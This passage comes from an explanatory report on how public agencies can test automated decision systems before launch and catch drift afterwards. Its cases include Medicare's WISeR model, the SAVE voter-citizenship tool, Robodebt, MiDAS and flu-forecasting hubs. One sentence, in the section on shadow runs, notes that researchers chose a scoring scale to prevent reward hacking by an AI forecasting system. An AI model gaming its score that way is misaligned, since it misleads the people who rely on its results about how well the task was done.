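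Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* cites *Washington Post* approval rates for Texas of about 62 percent initially and 84 percent after a physician's review. If both are shares of all requests, the review reversed 22 of every 38 initial refusals, or 58 percent, so a patient whose doctor gave up after the first refusal had a fair chance of missing a treatment that Medicare would have covered. Not all of the reversed refusals were necessarily mistakes, because some doctors may have sent missing paperwork.

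The companies also have a financial reason to refuse, because CMS pays them a share of the savings from each refusal that isn't overturned. CMS argues that wrong refusals are unprofitable because it audits decisions, pays nothing for refusals overturned on appeal, makes the companies bear the cost of unlimited resubmissions, and can expel inaccurate companies. EFF found that a low quality score reduces a company's pay by only 5 to 10 percent.

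Suppose a company earns $100 (an invented figure) for each refusal that stands, so 1,000 correct refusals earn it $100,000. If it also makes 500 wrong refusals and doctors get 200 of them reversed, the other 300 bring its earnings to $130,000. A 10 percent penalty reduces that to $117,000. The company still gains $17,000 from the wrong refusals, unless the resubmissions cost it more than that or CMS expels it.

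The companies mostly blamed the rushed start. Genzeon, in New Jersey, took full responsibility for its backlog, and Zyter, in Arizona, said its technical problems had not affected clinical reviews. Hanson notes that CMS's letters do not show that anyone lost necessary care. In the letters, CMS set deadlines and threatened to withhold payment within weeks of the launch, a faster reaction than Australia's or Michigan's. The failure so far is inadequate testing before the launch. EFF asked for any tests of the AI's accuracy but still says important questions about it remain, so outsiders can't yet judge whether the design is valid.

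### Out-of-date records: SAVE and Minab

SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements) is a federal search tool that states use to check whether people qualify for public benefits. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) expanded it in 2025 so that states could screen their voter rolls for noncitizens. beSpacific's *A Federal Tool to Check Voter Citizenship Keeps Making Mistakes* summarizes emails that ProPublica and The Texas Tribune obtained about how SAVE works. The tool first checks the Social Security Administration's citizenship data. If that data doesn't show that a voter is a citizen, DHS searches other databases, where finding and matching all of a person's records can be hard. States then receive a list of possible noncitizens.

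Many immigrants get a Social Security number years before they become citizens, and their records do not always show the change. The same investigation, which Techdirt republished, found that DHS had put the expanded tool into use before it could identify voters' latest citizenship status. DHS later had to correct results it had sent to at least five states.

Texas gives the best evidence on errors. The state ran more than 18 million registered voters through SAVE, according to the election news site Votebeat (2026), and sent the resulting list to its counties in the fall of 2025. The list had 2,724 names, about one voter in 6,600 (Contreras, 2026). Counties then wrote to these people, who had 30 days to respond.

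Hundreds of the flagged voters had registered through the state's public safety department, which requires proof of citizenship and keeps copies. The secretary of state's office had not checked the list against those copies before sending it to counties. Its spokeswoman told The Texas Tribune early on that counties had confirmed the citizenship of only "a handful" of voters, "which means the process is working exactly as it should". *Texas finds some registered voters wrongly flagged as noncitizens* (Contreras, 2026) reported that by July 2026 the office was telling counties to immediately reinstate anyone they had removed despite such proof. In September the state confirmed that nearly 600 flagged voters were citizens and referred 117 other people for investigation, according to *Texas and feds announce noncitizen voting charges against seven people* (Contreras, 2026).

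If those 600 were all on the original list, at least 22 percent of the flags were wrong. News From The States' *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (2026) reports the same percentage from an examination of SAVE, but it may draw on the same Texas cases, so it may not be independent confirmation. The true share could be much higher, because about 2,000 people on the list are in neither group. Some are surely noncitizens, but others may be citizens who moved, never opened the letter or couldn't find a document in time. A county can't tell which they are if it gets no reply.

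The known errors affect about one in 30,000 Texas voters. They make up so much of the list because noncitizens on the rolls are also rare, the same effect of scale that produced the pension agency's false death flags. States made about 60 million voter queries between January 2025 and April 2026, according to administration figures cited in *The Supreme Court is letting Trump use a faulty database for purges* (Hutzler, 2026), an article from a Democratic-aligned outlet. At the Texas rate, that would mean about 2,000 citizens wrongly flagged. This is a rough estimate because states differ in how many naturalized citizens they have and may have checked some voters twice.

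*Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters* (2025), an NPR story on Michigan Public's site, reports that the federal agency that runs SAVE said all states should adopt it to protect citizens' voting rights. A list of names to investigate can be useful even if a fifth of them are wrong, as long as someone investigates before anything happens to the voter. In Texas the records were out of date, and the state skipped a check it could have run on its own files. Immigrants become citizens every year and the share of outdated records can stay about the same, so this was not drift.

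Outdated information may also have contributed to a much deadlier error, a strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab during the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on February 28, 2026. The US military was using Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system, which reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude. Newsweek wrote in November that press reports citing US officials attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had released no findings by November 26, so outsiders cannot establish which step failed.

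### Errors that were there on the first day

Drift monitoring usually compares a system's recent results with its results at launch. Suppose Michigan had rechecked 100 automated fraud findings every month, and about 85 had been wrong each time. Drift monitoring would have shown no change for two years while the system accused tens of thousands of innocent people. The monthly rechecks would have exposed the problem only if someone had decided in advance how many errors were acceptable.

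VA's survivor benefits decisions show how an error can stay constant. An analyst reported before the rollout that the lists of evidence were incomplete, and inspectors found the same problem in decisions from 2023–24 and late 2025. An alarm triggered only by changes in results would have missed it. Robodebt was wrong about seasonal workers from its first letter to its last, so such an alarm would have missed that error too.

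The weekly correction that would have fixed Google's flu estimates would not have helped Robodebt either. If half the money Robodebt demanded was not owed, Centrelink could have made the total right by halving every debt. But the fruit picker would still have been billed A$2,925 she did not owe, and someone who really had hidden income would have repaid only half of what they owed.

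## How should an agency test a system before letting it decide?

Before launch, an agency should test for errors that would be present from the first day. No single test would have exposed all the earlier failures, because they had different causes. The tests below start with the cheapest. If a system fails one, there is little point in paying for the rest until it is fixed.

| Test | Earlier failure it could have exposed or limited |
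|---|---|
| 1. Compare the rule with the law | Robodebt's averaged incomes, MiDAS's unanswered questionnaires |
| 2. Replay past cases with the data of the day | SAVE's outdated citizenship records |
| 3. Compare with a simple baseline and with staff | Google Flu Trends from 2011 |
| 4. Try unusual periods and every affected group | Google's miss in the 2009 pandemic |
| 5. Run the whole pipeline | VA's defective letters to survivors |
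| 6. Run it on live cases without acting on the output | WISeR's unfinished software |
| 7. Hand over decisions in stages, reversible ones first | MiDAS's automatic fraud penalties |

### Does the rule match the law?

Officials can begin without any software, by checking whether the system's rule would give the right answer if every record were correct. They collect a few dozen cases in which they know all the facts, ask lawyers and experienced caseworkers to decide them under the law, and apply the rule by hand to the same cases. The cases have to include people with irregular work. A seasonal fruit picker's case would have exposed Robodebt's error, which would not have shown up for an office worker on a steady salary. MiDAS would have failed on the case of any honest claimant who never saw the questionnaire.

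A model trained on past decisions needs the same check on its labels. Two experienced caseworkers could independently sort the same 200 old files into fraud and honest mistakes. If they disagree on 30 files, a vendor's claim of 95 percent accuracy against such labels is weak evidence that the model can tell the two apart.

The check is useless if nobody can stop the project because of it. Robodebt went ahead despite the government lawyers' advice.

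### Replaying the past with the data of the day

In a rolling test, developers pick a past date, fit the system to the data available on that date, record its output, and repeat for the next week or month. In *Explainable Machine Learning for Macroeconomic and Financial Nowcasting*, Attolico (2025) recommends rolling tests and storing old vintages of the data as part of a procedure for nowcasts that inform decisions.

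Data vintages matter just as much for records about people. Suppose a voter became a citizen in March, but the federal record did not show it until September. A citizenship check in June would wrongly flag her. If developers test the system a year later on the corrected record, it will get her case right, and they will miss the error it would have made in June.

Skilled researchers make this mistake too. One example involves the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a CDC-supported project in which research teams publish weekly forecasts of US hospital admissions before anyone knows the outcome. CDC's *Behind the Model* explains that each forecast has at least 23 values, which give a median and a set of intervals around it. CDC combines the forecasts into an ensemble by taking the median of the teams' values. For the week ending October 24, 2026, CDC's *COVID-19 Ensemble Forecasts* (2026) predicted about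 3,600 admissions, with a 95 percent interval from 2,500 to 5,800.

The hub grades forecasts by the *weighted interval score* (WIS), for which lower is better. Take an interval that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, so that α is 0.05 for a 95 percent interval. Its score is

interval score = width + (2 ÷ α) × distance from the interval to the outcome

The distance is zero if the outcome falls inside. For K intervals, using the weights set out in *Bayesian Stacking via Proper Scoring Rule Optimization using a Gibbs Posterior* (2025),

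WIS = [½ × |outcome − median| + sum of (α ÷ 2 × interval score)] ÷ (K + ½)

A forecaster therefore loses points for missing the outcome and for giving a very wide interval to avoid missing it. The table compares CDC's October forecast with an invented one that has the same median but a much narrower 95 percent interval. The outcomes are also invented, and each forecast has only one interval to keep the arithmetic short.

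| Admissions in the end | WIS with interval 2,500–5,800 | WIS with interval 3,400–3,800 |
|---|---|---|
| 3,700 | 88 | 40 |
| 4,000 | 188 | 273 |
| 7,000 | 1,988 | 3,273 |

The confident forecaster does better only if the confidence was justified.

The Google paper *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Nature*) tested an AI system called ERA against this hub. ERA uses a language model to write a program, scores the program, and keeps rewriting the most promising versions. For each week of the 2024–25 season, it chose the forecasting program that had done best over the previous six weeks. ERA's average WIS was 26, compared with 29 for the hub's ensemble.

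The test moved through the season in chronological order, but it used the data as they stood on May 1, 2025, after hospitals had corrected many of their reports. The hub's teams had worked with the uncorrected numbers. Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, obtained Google's forecasts and sorted them by how much hospitals later revised the most recent figure available at the time of each forecast.

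| Later change in the latest figure | Share of forecasts | ERA's WIS ÷ ensemble's WIS |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1–5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5–10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10–25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| Over 25% | 18% | 0.69 |
| All | 100% | 0.89 |

ERA was no better than the ensemble where the data had hardly changed. The holiday week of December 28, 2024 supplied 28 percent of its total advantage. Bracher and Funk conclude that revisions explain virtually the whole gain. That may be slightly too strong, because changes of 1 to 5 percent in the data don't easily explain an advantage of 8 percent. But when they sorted the forecasts by the change in the number of admissions rather than the percentage change, they found ERA only 2 percent better across the three-fifths where the figure had changed by ten admissions or fewer. Rerunning ERA on the data available when each forecast was due would settle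 how much of its advantage was real.

### Beating a simple rule, and beating the staff

A fair replay gives an error rate, but the agency also needs something to compare it with. For a nowcast, the obvious comparison is the last official figure, which was more accurate than Google Flu Trends for three seasons in a row.

FluSight, CDC's flu forecasting challenge, makes this comparison every season. Its baseline carries forward last week's hospital admissions and adds intervals based on how much the number usually changes in a week. In CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*, the baseline beat nine of the 28 models CDC scored. Forecasts of COVID-19 cases did worse. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) found that only 7 of 22 teams beat the baseline for the states. These teams were experienced and knew their scores would be public,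 so an agency should not assume that a vendor's model will beat a simple rule.

FluSight's ensemble has done much better than most single models. These ratios come from scores that Frutos and colleagues report, and a ratio below 1 means the ensemble beat the baseline.

| Season | Ensemble's WIS ÷ baseline's, national | Same for states | Outcomes inside the national 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
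| 2022–23 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 81% |
| 2023–24 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 91% |
| 2024–25 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 92% |

The ratio can mislead because it also improves when the baseline gets worse. The ensemble's national score worsened from 1,804 in 2023–24 to 2,828 in 2024–25, a season with several peaks and rapid changes. Its lead over the baseline still grew, because the baseline carries last week's number forward, which works badly in such a season.

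A sensible refinement can also fail in one season and work in another. Frutos and colleagues gave more weight to teams that had recently been accurate. In 2022–23, an average weighted by the previous six weeks had a national score (higher is worse) 3.6 times as high as CDC's plain median and 2.5 times as high as the baseline. In 2024–25, averages weighted by the latest two or four weeks were the best of all. An agency that tested on only one season could have confidently chosen either the plain median or a weighted average, depending on the season.

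For decisions about people, the most important comparison is with current staff practice. Many agencies will first have to measure that practice by having experts decide a random sample of past cases again without seeing the original decisions. The system may do better on some questions and staff on others. *Beyond Traditional Surveillance* (2025) compared predictions from experts and a model for the 2024–25 flu season. The experts gave a probability of 0.25 to the true share of cases caused by the H3 subtype, while the model gave it 0.06. Both gave a low probability to the true height of Pennsylvania's hospital peak, and their predictions were about equally far off. An agency might therefore find that its system is better at reading payslips and its staff better at judging excuses, and divide the work accordingly.

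### Unusual periods and test sets full of rare cases

An agency should include the worst periods on record in its test and score them separately. Google tested its system on a mostly ordinary winter, which didn't reveal how it would perform in the pandemic. Lopez and colleagues found that the share of outcomes inside the 95 percent intervals fell below 50 percent during the growth phases of three COVID-19 waves. For the last case forecasts that CDC posted, in December 2021, reported cases fell outside the intervals in most places even one week ahead. Averaged over the whole period, the ensemble still beat the baseline.

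Developers can invent conditions that have not occurred before. A benefits office might simulate a factory closure that brings in 5,000 claims in one week, or a month in which employers' wage reports arrive late.

However, a test set full of unusual cases gives a misleading picture of ordinary use. Metzl, Kapsreiter and colleagues (2026) showed this in October in *How Wet-Biased Datasets Shape the Training and Mislead the Evaluation*, using a model that turns satellite images of Germany into rain maps for the next half hour. Researchers often fill their test sets with rain because heavy rain is rare and matters most. Metzl and colleagues tested the model on two sets of 122,644 image sequences, one drawn at random and the other drawn to favor rain, so that a completely dry sequence had only a 0.4 percent chance of inclusion. They then divided the area where the model predicted at least light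 rain by the area where such rain fell, a ratio that equals 1 for a perfect model.

On the rain-heavy set the model scored 0.69, so it seemed to predict too little rain. On the random set, which resembled real use, it scored 1.54, so it predicted far too much. A developer who trusted the rain-heavy test would have adjusted the model in the wrong direction. Metzl and colleagues found the same problem when they compared three strengths of a setting that controls how closely the model follows the satellite images. The strongest setting did best on most scores on the rain-heavy set, while the weakest did best on the main checks for too much or too little rain on the random set. The results on the two sets matched only for heavier rain, where the model predicted too little on both.

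Fraud tests can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a vendor tests a model on 500 fraudulent claims and 500 honest ones. The model flags 90 percent of the fraudulent claims and 5 percent of the honest ones, which makes 450 correct flags and 25 wrong ones, so about 95 percent of the flags are right. But if only 1 percent of the claims an agency receives are fraudulent, the model will make 900 correct flags and 4,950 wrong ones for every 100,000 claims, so only about 15 percent of the flags will be right.

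The agency can correct for this by weighting each case in inverse proportion to its chance of being in the test set. In this example, each fraudulent case stands for 2 real claims and each honest one for 198, so the 25 honest cases wrongly flagged in the test stand for 4,950 wrong flags. Metzl and colleagues used this method to recover a score of 1.54 from the rain-heavy set. The method works only if every kind of case had some chance of inclusion and the developers know that chance. If a test set contains only claims that investigators picked, no weighting can represent the claims they ignored.

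### How many cases are enough?

Suppose a system gets 300 randomly chosen cases right. If its true error rate were 1 percent, the chance of such a clean result would be 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or 4.9 percent. At the usual 95 percent confidence, the test therefore rules out error rates above about 1 percent and nothing lower. In general, after n cases with no errors, the highest rate that remains plausible is about 3 ÷ n. (For small samples the table uses the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n).)

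| Cases checked, no errors found | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A sample can miss errors concentrated in a small group. If 5 percent of claimants are seasonal workers, a sample of 300 includes about 15 of them. A system that was wrong for 18 percent of seasonal workers and right for everyone else would have an overall error rate of 0.9 percent, and could easily pass. The agency therefore needs about 300 cases from each group it wants to protect, and must reweight them to calculate the overall error rate.

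Sampling quickly becomes impractical for errors that are rare but grave. Suppose a system wrongly cuts off a seriously ill person once in 10,000 cases. A test of 300 cases has a 97 percent chance of finding no such error. Ruling out a rate that high requires checking 30,000 cases, which would take one person more than eight years at half an hour each. For errors like this, an agency has to rely on deliberately difficult test cases and hard limits on what the system may do, or leave the decision with a person.

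If a system makes one error in 300 cases, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 1.6 percent. A test that allows for one error needs about 475 cases to rule out a rate of 1 percent. The agency has to set the number of cases in advance, because a team that keeps adding cases until the result looks good will eventually pass a bad system. The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. A test on 300 claims from the same week, all checked against the same tax file, does not show what happens when the next file is faulty.

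Comparing a system with staff takes more cases than testing it for gross errors. Suppose staff are wrong 5 percent of the time and the system 4 percent. If each handles different cases, the agency needs about 6,700 cases per side for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If both decide the same cases, and exactly one of them is wrong in 3 percent of those, about 2,400 cases are enough. For yes-or-no decisions, experts can measure the difference by examining only the 70 or so cases where the two disagree, since cases where both are right or both are wrong don't affect it. To estimate how often both are wrong, the experts also need to examine a random sample of the cases where the two agree.

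### From the scanned letter to the reply

Because errors add up along a pipeline, the agency also has to test the systems together. Testers should start with the claimant's original documents and end with the letter the claimant would receive. VA could have found the defects in its letters to survivors by checking a few finished letters against the legal requirements.

The agency also needs to test each model on the output of the model before it in the pipeline, including the worst output, such as the blurriest images in rainfall nowcasting. Engineers can plant faults, such as removing a page from a medical file or entering a year's pay as a month's, and record whether the pipeline stops, passes the case to a person or carries on. If the agency replaces a model, it has to repeat the test, even if the vendor reports the same accuracy for the new one.

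An agency should test the system on as many cases as it would handle in actual use, and include the people who will deal with the results. If the system flags far more people than the office can check, it is unusable, even if each step looks good on its own.

### A shadow run

The strongest evidence comes from a *shadow run*, in which the system works on live cases and the agency records and scores its outputs without acting on them. Staff decide the same cases as usual and must not see the system's answers, because they might copy them. A shadow run avoids most of the hindsight that can affect a test on old data, because nobody knows the outcomes yet.

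CDC saw live results from a new flu forecasting method before adopting it. According to *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts for seasonal influenza in the U.S.*, research teams built an ensemble that weighted 21 forecasting systems by past accuracy. They tested it on seven past seasons, then ran it live in 2017–18 alongside the simple average that CDC was using. CDC adopted the ensemble for the following season.

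Live results can differ greatly from retrospective ones. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) describes Influpaint, which treats a flu season as a partly blank picture and fills in the rest. Influpaint's live entry in the 2023–24 season ranked 24th of 27 models, and only 72 percent of outcomes fell inside its 90 percent intervals. In a later rerun of that season under the best settings, it ranked 5th of 32. The live entry used an earlier version, so some of the gap reflects real improvement, and the live entry for 2024–25 was among the top models. But an agency that saw only the rerun could not have told how much of the 5th place came from hindsight.

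Google's system has since passed the live test. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system wrote its own models for flu, COVID-19 and RSV and submitted forecasts throughout the 2025–26 season. Its combined forecasts matched or beat CDC's ensembles for all three diseases, and Bracher and Funk report that they topped the leader boards. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) lists Google among the teams that contribute forecasts.

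This is much better evidence that AI can build good forecasting models, even for RSV, where there was little past data to learn from. It does not confirm the 11 percent gain claimed for 2024–25, because Google had substantially revised the method and now combined several programs instead of picking one. Still, anyone who dismissed the system because of the flawed retrospective test would have been wrong about it. Martinson and colleagues had to choose the scoring scale carefully to prevent reward hacking, in which a system finds ways to raise its score without doing the task better. When AI writes the software, the final test should therefore use cases and measures that the AI did not optimize for.

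An agency should publish its success criteria before the test begins. Researchers did this for COVID-19 forecasts in *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*. Their combined forecast clearly beat the baseline for deaths but not, over the whole study, for cases three and four weeks ahead. If they had chosen the measure afterwards, they could have reported only the results for deaths. A benefits office might commit to an overall error rate below that of its staff, no more than one error in 475 cases for any listed group, and no wrongly stopped payments for anyone on a list of vulnerable claimants. It should also state what happens if the system misses a target. Such a rule could have delayed WISeR in Ohio when Innovaccer reported that its software was incomplete.

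The agency has to keep the model version, its hidden instructions and the software around it unchanged during the run. At the rate of change that Chauvin and colleagues measured, a pipeline with three hosted language models would have about a one-in-four chance of staying unchanged for six months. If anything changes, the earlier cases are no longer reliable evidence about the new version, and the agency has to restart the count. The run should also be long enough to include the busiest part of the year. FluSight's teams submit forecasts for a whole season, and in 2023–24 their intervals contained the smallest share of outcomes in the week of the peak.

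A shadow run does not have to be elaborate. For SAVE, Texas could have started by checking the federal list against its own files.

### Handing over in stages

A shadow run cannot show how people react once the system's decisions count. Claimants may change what they write, staff may stop checking, and the decisions may shape the data the agency collects next. So the agency should hand over a small share of decisions first, choosing those it can most easily undo.

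Approving a benefit is usually easier to undo than refusing one. If VA let its software for survivors' claims refuse benefits as well as grant them, bereaved families would bear the cost of wrong refusals. But an approval is reversible only if the agency is prepared to absorb the loss, because demanding the money back later would put someone who did nothing wrong in debt for the agency's mistake.

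A decision can do harm before an agency reverses it, so the power to reverse it is not a sufficient safeguard. Michigan had already taken people's money by the time it reversed its fraud findings. A benefits office could start by automating renewals for people whose circumstances have not changed, then move to new approvals, and leave refusals and penalties to staff unless it gathers much stronger evidence. If experts check the first 300 automatic decisions and find no errors, the office knows only that the error rate is probably below 1 percent. That may be enough evidence to automate the next few thousand renewals, but not a million.

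At each stage, the office should randomly assign eligible cases to the system or to staff. Michigan did not do this, so it remains unclear how much staff involvement improved the fraud findings. Doing so would have shown this within months.

### What waiting costs

A serious objection to all this testing is that it can take a year or more, while claimants wait and overworked staff go on making mistakes. If a system is better than the staff, every month of delay harms people it would have helped.

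An agency can weigh the harm of delaying a good system against the harm of adopting a bad one by comparing each with its staff. Suppose staff decide 10,000 claims a month and get 6 percent wrong, while a new system might get 4 percent wrong if it is good or 15 percent if it is bad. A four-month shadow run, with staff still making the decisions, covers 40,000 claims. If the system is good, the delay leads to 800 extra errors. If it is bad, the run prevents 3,600. The run therefore reduces expected errors if the chance that the system is bad is above 18 percent (800 ÷ 4,400). The true threshold is probably lower, because a bad system could stay in use for much longer than four months, as MiDAS did. The agency also needs to consider waiting time. If staff take eight weeks and the system takes a minute, the agency might reasonably accept a shorter run, or begin automatic approvals while it is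 still testing refusals.

Launching early does not always save time, either, as patients in Ohio found when WISeR began on schedule.

If an agency finds that its staff do worse than the system, it has a good reason to adopt the system sooner. But it also needs to set a maximum error rate, because the staff may be wrong very often. Michigan reversed nearly half of its staff-assisted fraud findings, so a system that was wrong a third of the time would have been a clear improvement but still too inaccurate to garnish anyone's wages.

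## How can drift be caught in use, and what should happen then?

A system that was accurate enough at launch can get worse later because a vendor replaces a model, a law changes or claimants start sending different documents. An agency can see some signs the same day, but they are weak evidence of whether its decisions are right. Better evidence takes months, and for some decisions the agency will never have it unless it sets out to collect it.

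### What an agency can watch

| Signal | Typical delay | Problems it can show | Problems it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Same day | A missing file, a new form, a surge in claims | Concept drift |
| Mix of outputs | Same day | A jump in refusals from 10 to 15 percent | Wrong refusals and wrong approvals that offset each other |
| Staff overrides | Days | A type of case that staff keep correcting | Errors in cases that staff don't check |
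| Appeals | Weeks or months | Wrong refusals that people contest | Wrong payments, and refusals that people accept |
| True outcomes | Days for flu figures, months or never for a benefit claim | Actual errors | Errors in the reference data |

The early signals can still justify action. CMS wrote to Virtix about its pattern of refusals less than three months after WISeR began, before anyone had established which refusals were wrong.

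An agency can also run the same few hundred old cases through its pipeline every night. The inputs never change, so a clear change in the answers means something in the system has changed, such as a vendor's model. A language model's answers to the same question can vary from day to day, so the agency first has to measure the normal variation.

### Harmless changes and hidden errors

Many changes in the inputs don't matter. maggie-lee's *Percent of outpatient doctor visits for influenza-like symptoms* (2014), a copy of CDC's weekly data, lists 1,248 providers reporting in the last week of September 2012 and 1,932 a week later, when the new flu season's reporting began. An input monitor would probably have raised an alarm, but the share of visits for flu-like illness only moved from 1.29 to 1.23 percent.

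False alarms multiply when an agency monitors many inputs. Suppose it tests 50 of them every day, and each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 92 percent a day. Dividing the 5 percent by the number of tests (the *Bonferroni correction*) brings the daily chance back to about 5 percent. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) tried this correction on common drift detectors in simulated 30-day runs. It greatly reduced false alarms, but often made the detectors worse at detecting real drift. If the false alarms continue, though, engineers start to ignore the monitor or turn it off.

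The average error rate can hide a harmful change. Suppose seasonal workers make up 5 percent of a benefits office's claimants. The system's error rate for them rises from 6 to 25 percent, while its rate for everyone else falls from 4 to 3 percent. The overall rate is 4.1 percent both before and after. The office would see the problem only if it tracked the error rate for seasonal workers separately.

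### The cumulative sum chart

A small error that repeats every week is easy to overlook, because no single week looks bad. The *cumulative sum chart*, or CUSUM, adds the errors up:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + e_t − k)

Here e_t is the error in week t, and S_t is a running total that starts at zero. The allowance k is the error the agency tolerates each week. An error below k lowers the total, but the total never goes below zero, so a long run of small errors cannot offset large errors later. The chart raises an alarm when S_t exceeds a threshold, h.

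The table uses invented errors in percentage points, with k set to 0.25 and h to 1. In one series the estimates drift upwards, and in the other a news story disturbs them for one week.

| Week | Error (drift) | S_t | Error (news story) | S_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.0 | 0.40 |
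| 6 | 0.6 | 0.80 | −0.1 | 0.05 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 1.05 (alarm) | 0.1 | 0 |

The chart catches the drift in week 7, although no single error is above 0.6. If h were 0.5, the chart would catch the drift a week earlier, but the news story would set off a false alarm in week 4. The agency also needs a second chart with the signs reversed, to catch estimates that are too low.

A standard approximation shows how much is given up to catch drift sooner, assuming that the errors are independent and follow a bell curve. In the table, h is measured in standard deviations (the typical size of a random error), k is half a standard deviation, and the drift is assumed to add one standard deviation to every error.

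| Threshold h | Average time between false alarms | Average delay in catching the drift |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 4 | 6.5 years | 8 weeks |
| 6 | 49 years | 12 weeks |

Each step adds four weeks of delay but makes false alarms about eight times rarer. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) proves more generally that, for its own chart, the time between false alarms grows at least exponentially with h.

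Alarm thresholds give less consistent results on real data. *KAISEN* (2026) tested thresholds of 4, 6 and 8 on models that predict patients' health risks, repeating the simulation with three random seeds. At a threshold of 6, all 27 false alarms came from one seed, and seven of the eight missed drifts came from another. The paper recommends no default threshold. It advises users to decide how many false alarms they can accept, then set the threshold using data from their own population.

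Google Flu Trends would have set off a simple version of the chart long before its notorious estimate of January 2013. This version uses only the direction of each error, setting e_t to 1 if the estimate is too high and −1 if it is too low. With k at 0.5, each overestimate adds 0.5 to the total and each underestimate subtracts 1.5. With h at 4, nine straight weeks of overestimates are enough to set off an alarm.

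Lazer and colleagues found that Google's estimates were too high in all but eight of the 108 weeks from late August 2011. If the first nine weeks were all high, the alarm would have come in October 2011. Even if all eight exceptions came early, the total would have passed 4 by the 41st week, at the start of June 2012, seven months before the notorious estimate.

If high and low weeks were equally likely and independent, this chart would give a false alarm about once in 15 years. Real errors tend to persist, so false alarms would be more frequent. Lazer and colleagues could detect this persistence in the errors of Google's 2013 model after only 30 weeks.

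If a chart uses the size of the errors, how quickly it reacts depends on how the agency measures them. Google's estimate was 65 percent too high in the first week of 2012, but in percentage points that error was about a fifth as large as its error a year later. A chart in percentage points would therefore have reacted slowly that winter. An agency that recalibrates its model should also chart the uncorrected errors, because the correction can hide a growing fault.

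The chart can also detect errors present from the first day if the agency compares results with a fixed limit rather than with the results at launch. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) did this for 21 combinations of model and dataset, with a limit of 0.1 on a measure of unfairness between groups. The chart flagged nine within two steps because they had never met the limit. It flagged another five at seven or eight steps into a simulated drift and never flagged the remaining seven. For one of those seven, the measure rose from 0.010 to about 0.13, but not for long enough to set off the alarm.

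### Is the decision still good enough?

Sometimes an agency needs to know whether a standing decision, such as how to divide a city between patrols, is still a good one. The data may change without making a different decision better. Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu (2026), in *Deciding When to Decide*, propose a test for this called RADAR. It estimates the following gap:

gap = average cost of the current decision − average cost of the best alternative

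Both costs are for present conditions. RADAR recommends a new decision only if the gap is clearly larger than the agency's chosen tolerance, τ.

The costs depend on how the planner weighs different aims, such as short response times against equal workloads, and planners rarely write those weights down. RADAR works them out in three steps:

1. It assumes that the decision was the best available when the planner made it, and looks for the weights that would make this true on the old data.
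2. It splits the recent data randomly in half and uses the first half to find the best decision under those weights.
3. It compares the costs of the old and new decisions on the second half. If it used the same half for both steps, the new decision would look better than it is, because RADAR chose it to fit those data.

With m cases in the second half, and s for the standard deviation of the cost differences, RADAR raises an alarm when

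√m × (estimated gap − τ) ÷ s > z

where z is 1.64 if the agency accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm.

In one experiment, a shop divides its shelf space between clothing, footwear and accessories, and images of products stand for customers' demand. A harmless shift changes the kinds of clothing people want but not each group's share of demand. A harmful one changes the shares, so that a different division would be better, but has little effect on the cost of the current one. These are the shares of 50 runs in which each method raised an alarm at the strongest shift that Zheng and colleagues report for both cases:

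| Method | Harmless shift | Harmful shift |
|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 6% | 68% |
| Test for any change in the inputs | 100% | 66% |
| Test for a change in the inputs' average | 100% | 14% |
| Tracking the current decision's cost | 6% | 4% |

RADAR's advantage was that it did not raise an alarm when nothing needed to change. It caught the harmful shift only slightly more often than the general input test did, and missed it in about a third of cases. Monitoring the shop's costs almost never revealed the shift, because they stayed about the same while a better option became available.

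Zheng and colleagues also applied RADAR to Atlanta's police zones. The city groups 78 small patrol areas into six zones, and it used one plan from December 2011 to March 2019. RADAR first raised an alarm in June 2016, while the ordinary change detector raised one at every check. Workloads became more unequal in 2017. The replacement plan reduced the imbalance by 43 percent and the response time for urgent calls by 5.8 percent. These results show that a better plan existed by 2019, but nobody knows when the old plan stopped being adequate, so the June 2016 date is hard to verify.

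A more serious limit for public agencies is that RADAR's first step assumes the original decision was a good one. If a plan was unfair from the start, RADAR may infer weights that make the unfairness look intended. Several sets of weights can also explain the same decision. If some put the gap above the tolerance and others put it below, more data will not show which weights are right, and someone has to ask the planners what they were trying to achieve. Zheng and colleagues warn that the absence of an alarm does not prove that a decision is adequate.

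### Outcomes that nobody sees

A benefits office rarely learns whether the people it refused were eligible. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, in which past decisions determine which outcomes are observed. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from child welfare, policing and financial auditing. Employers have the same problem because, as *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) notes, they learn how good an applicant is only if they interview that person.

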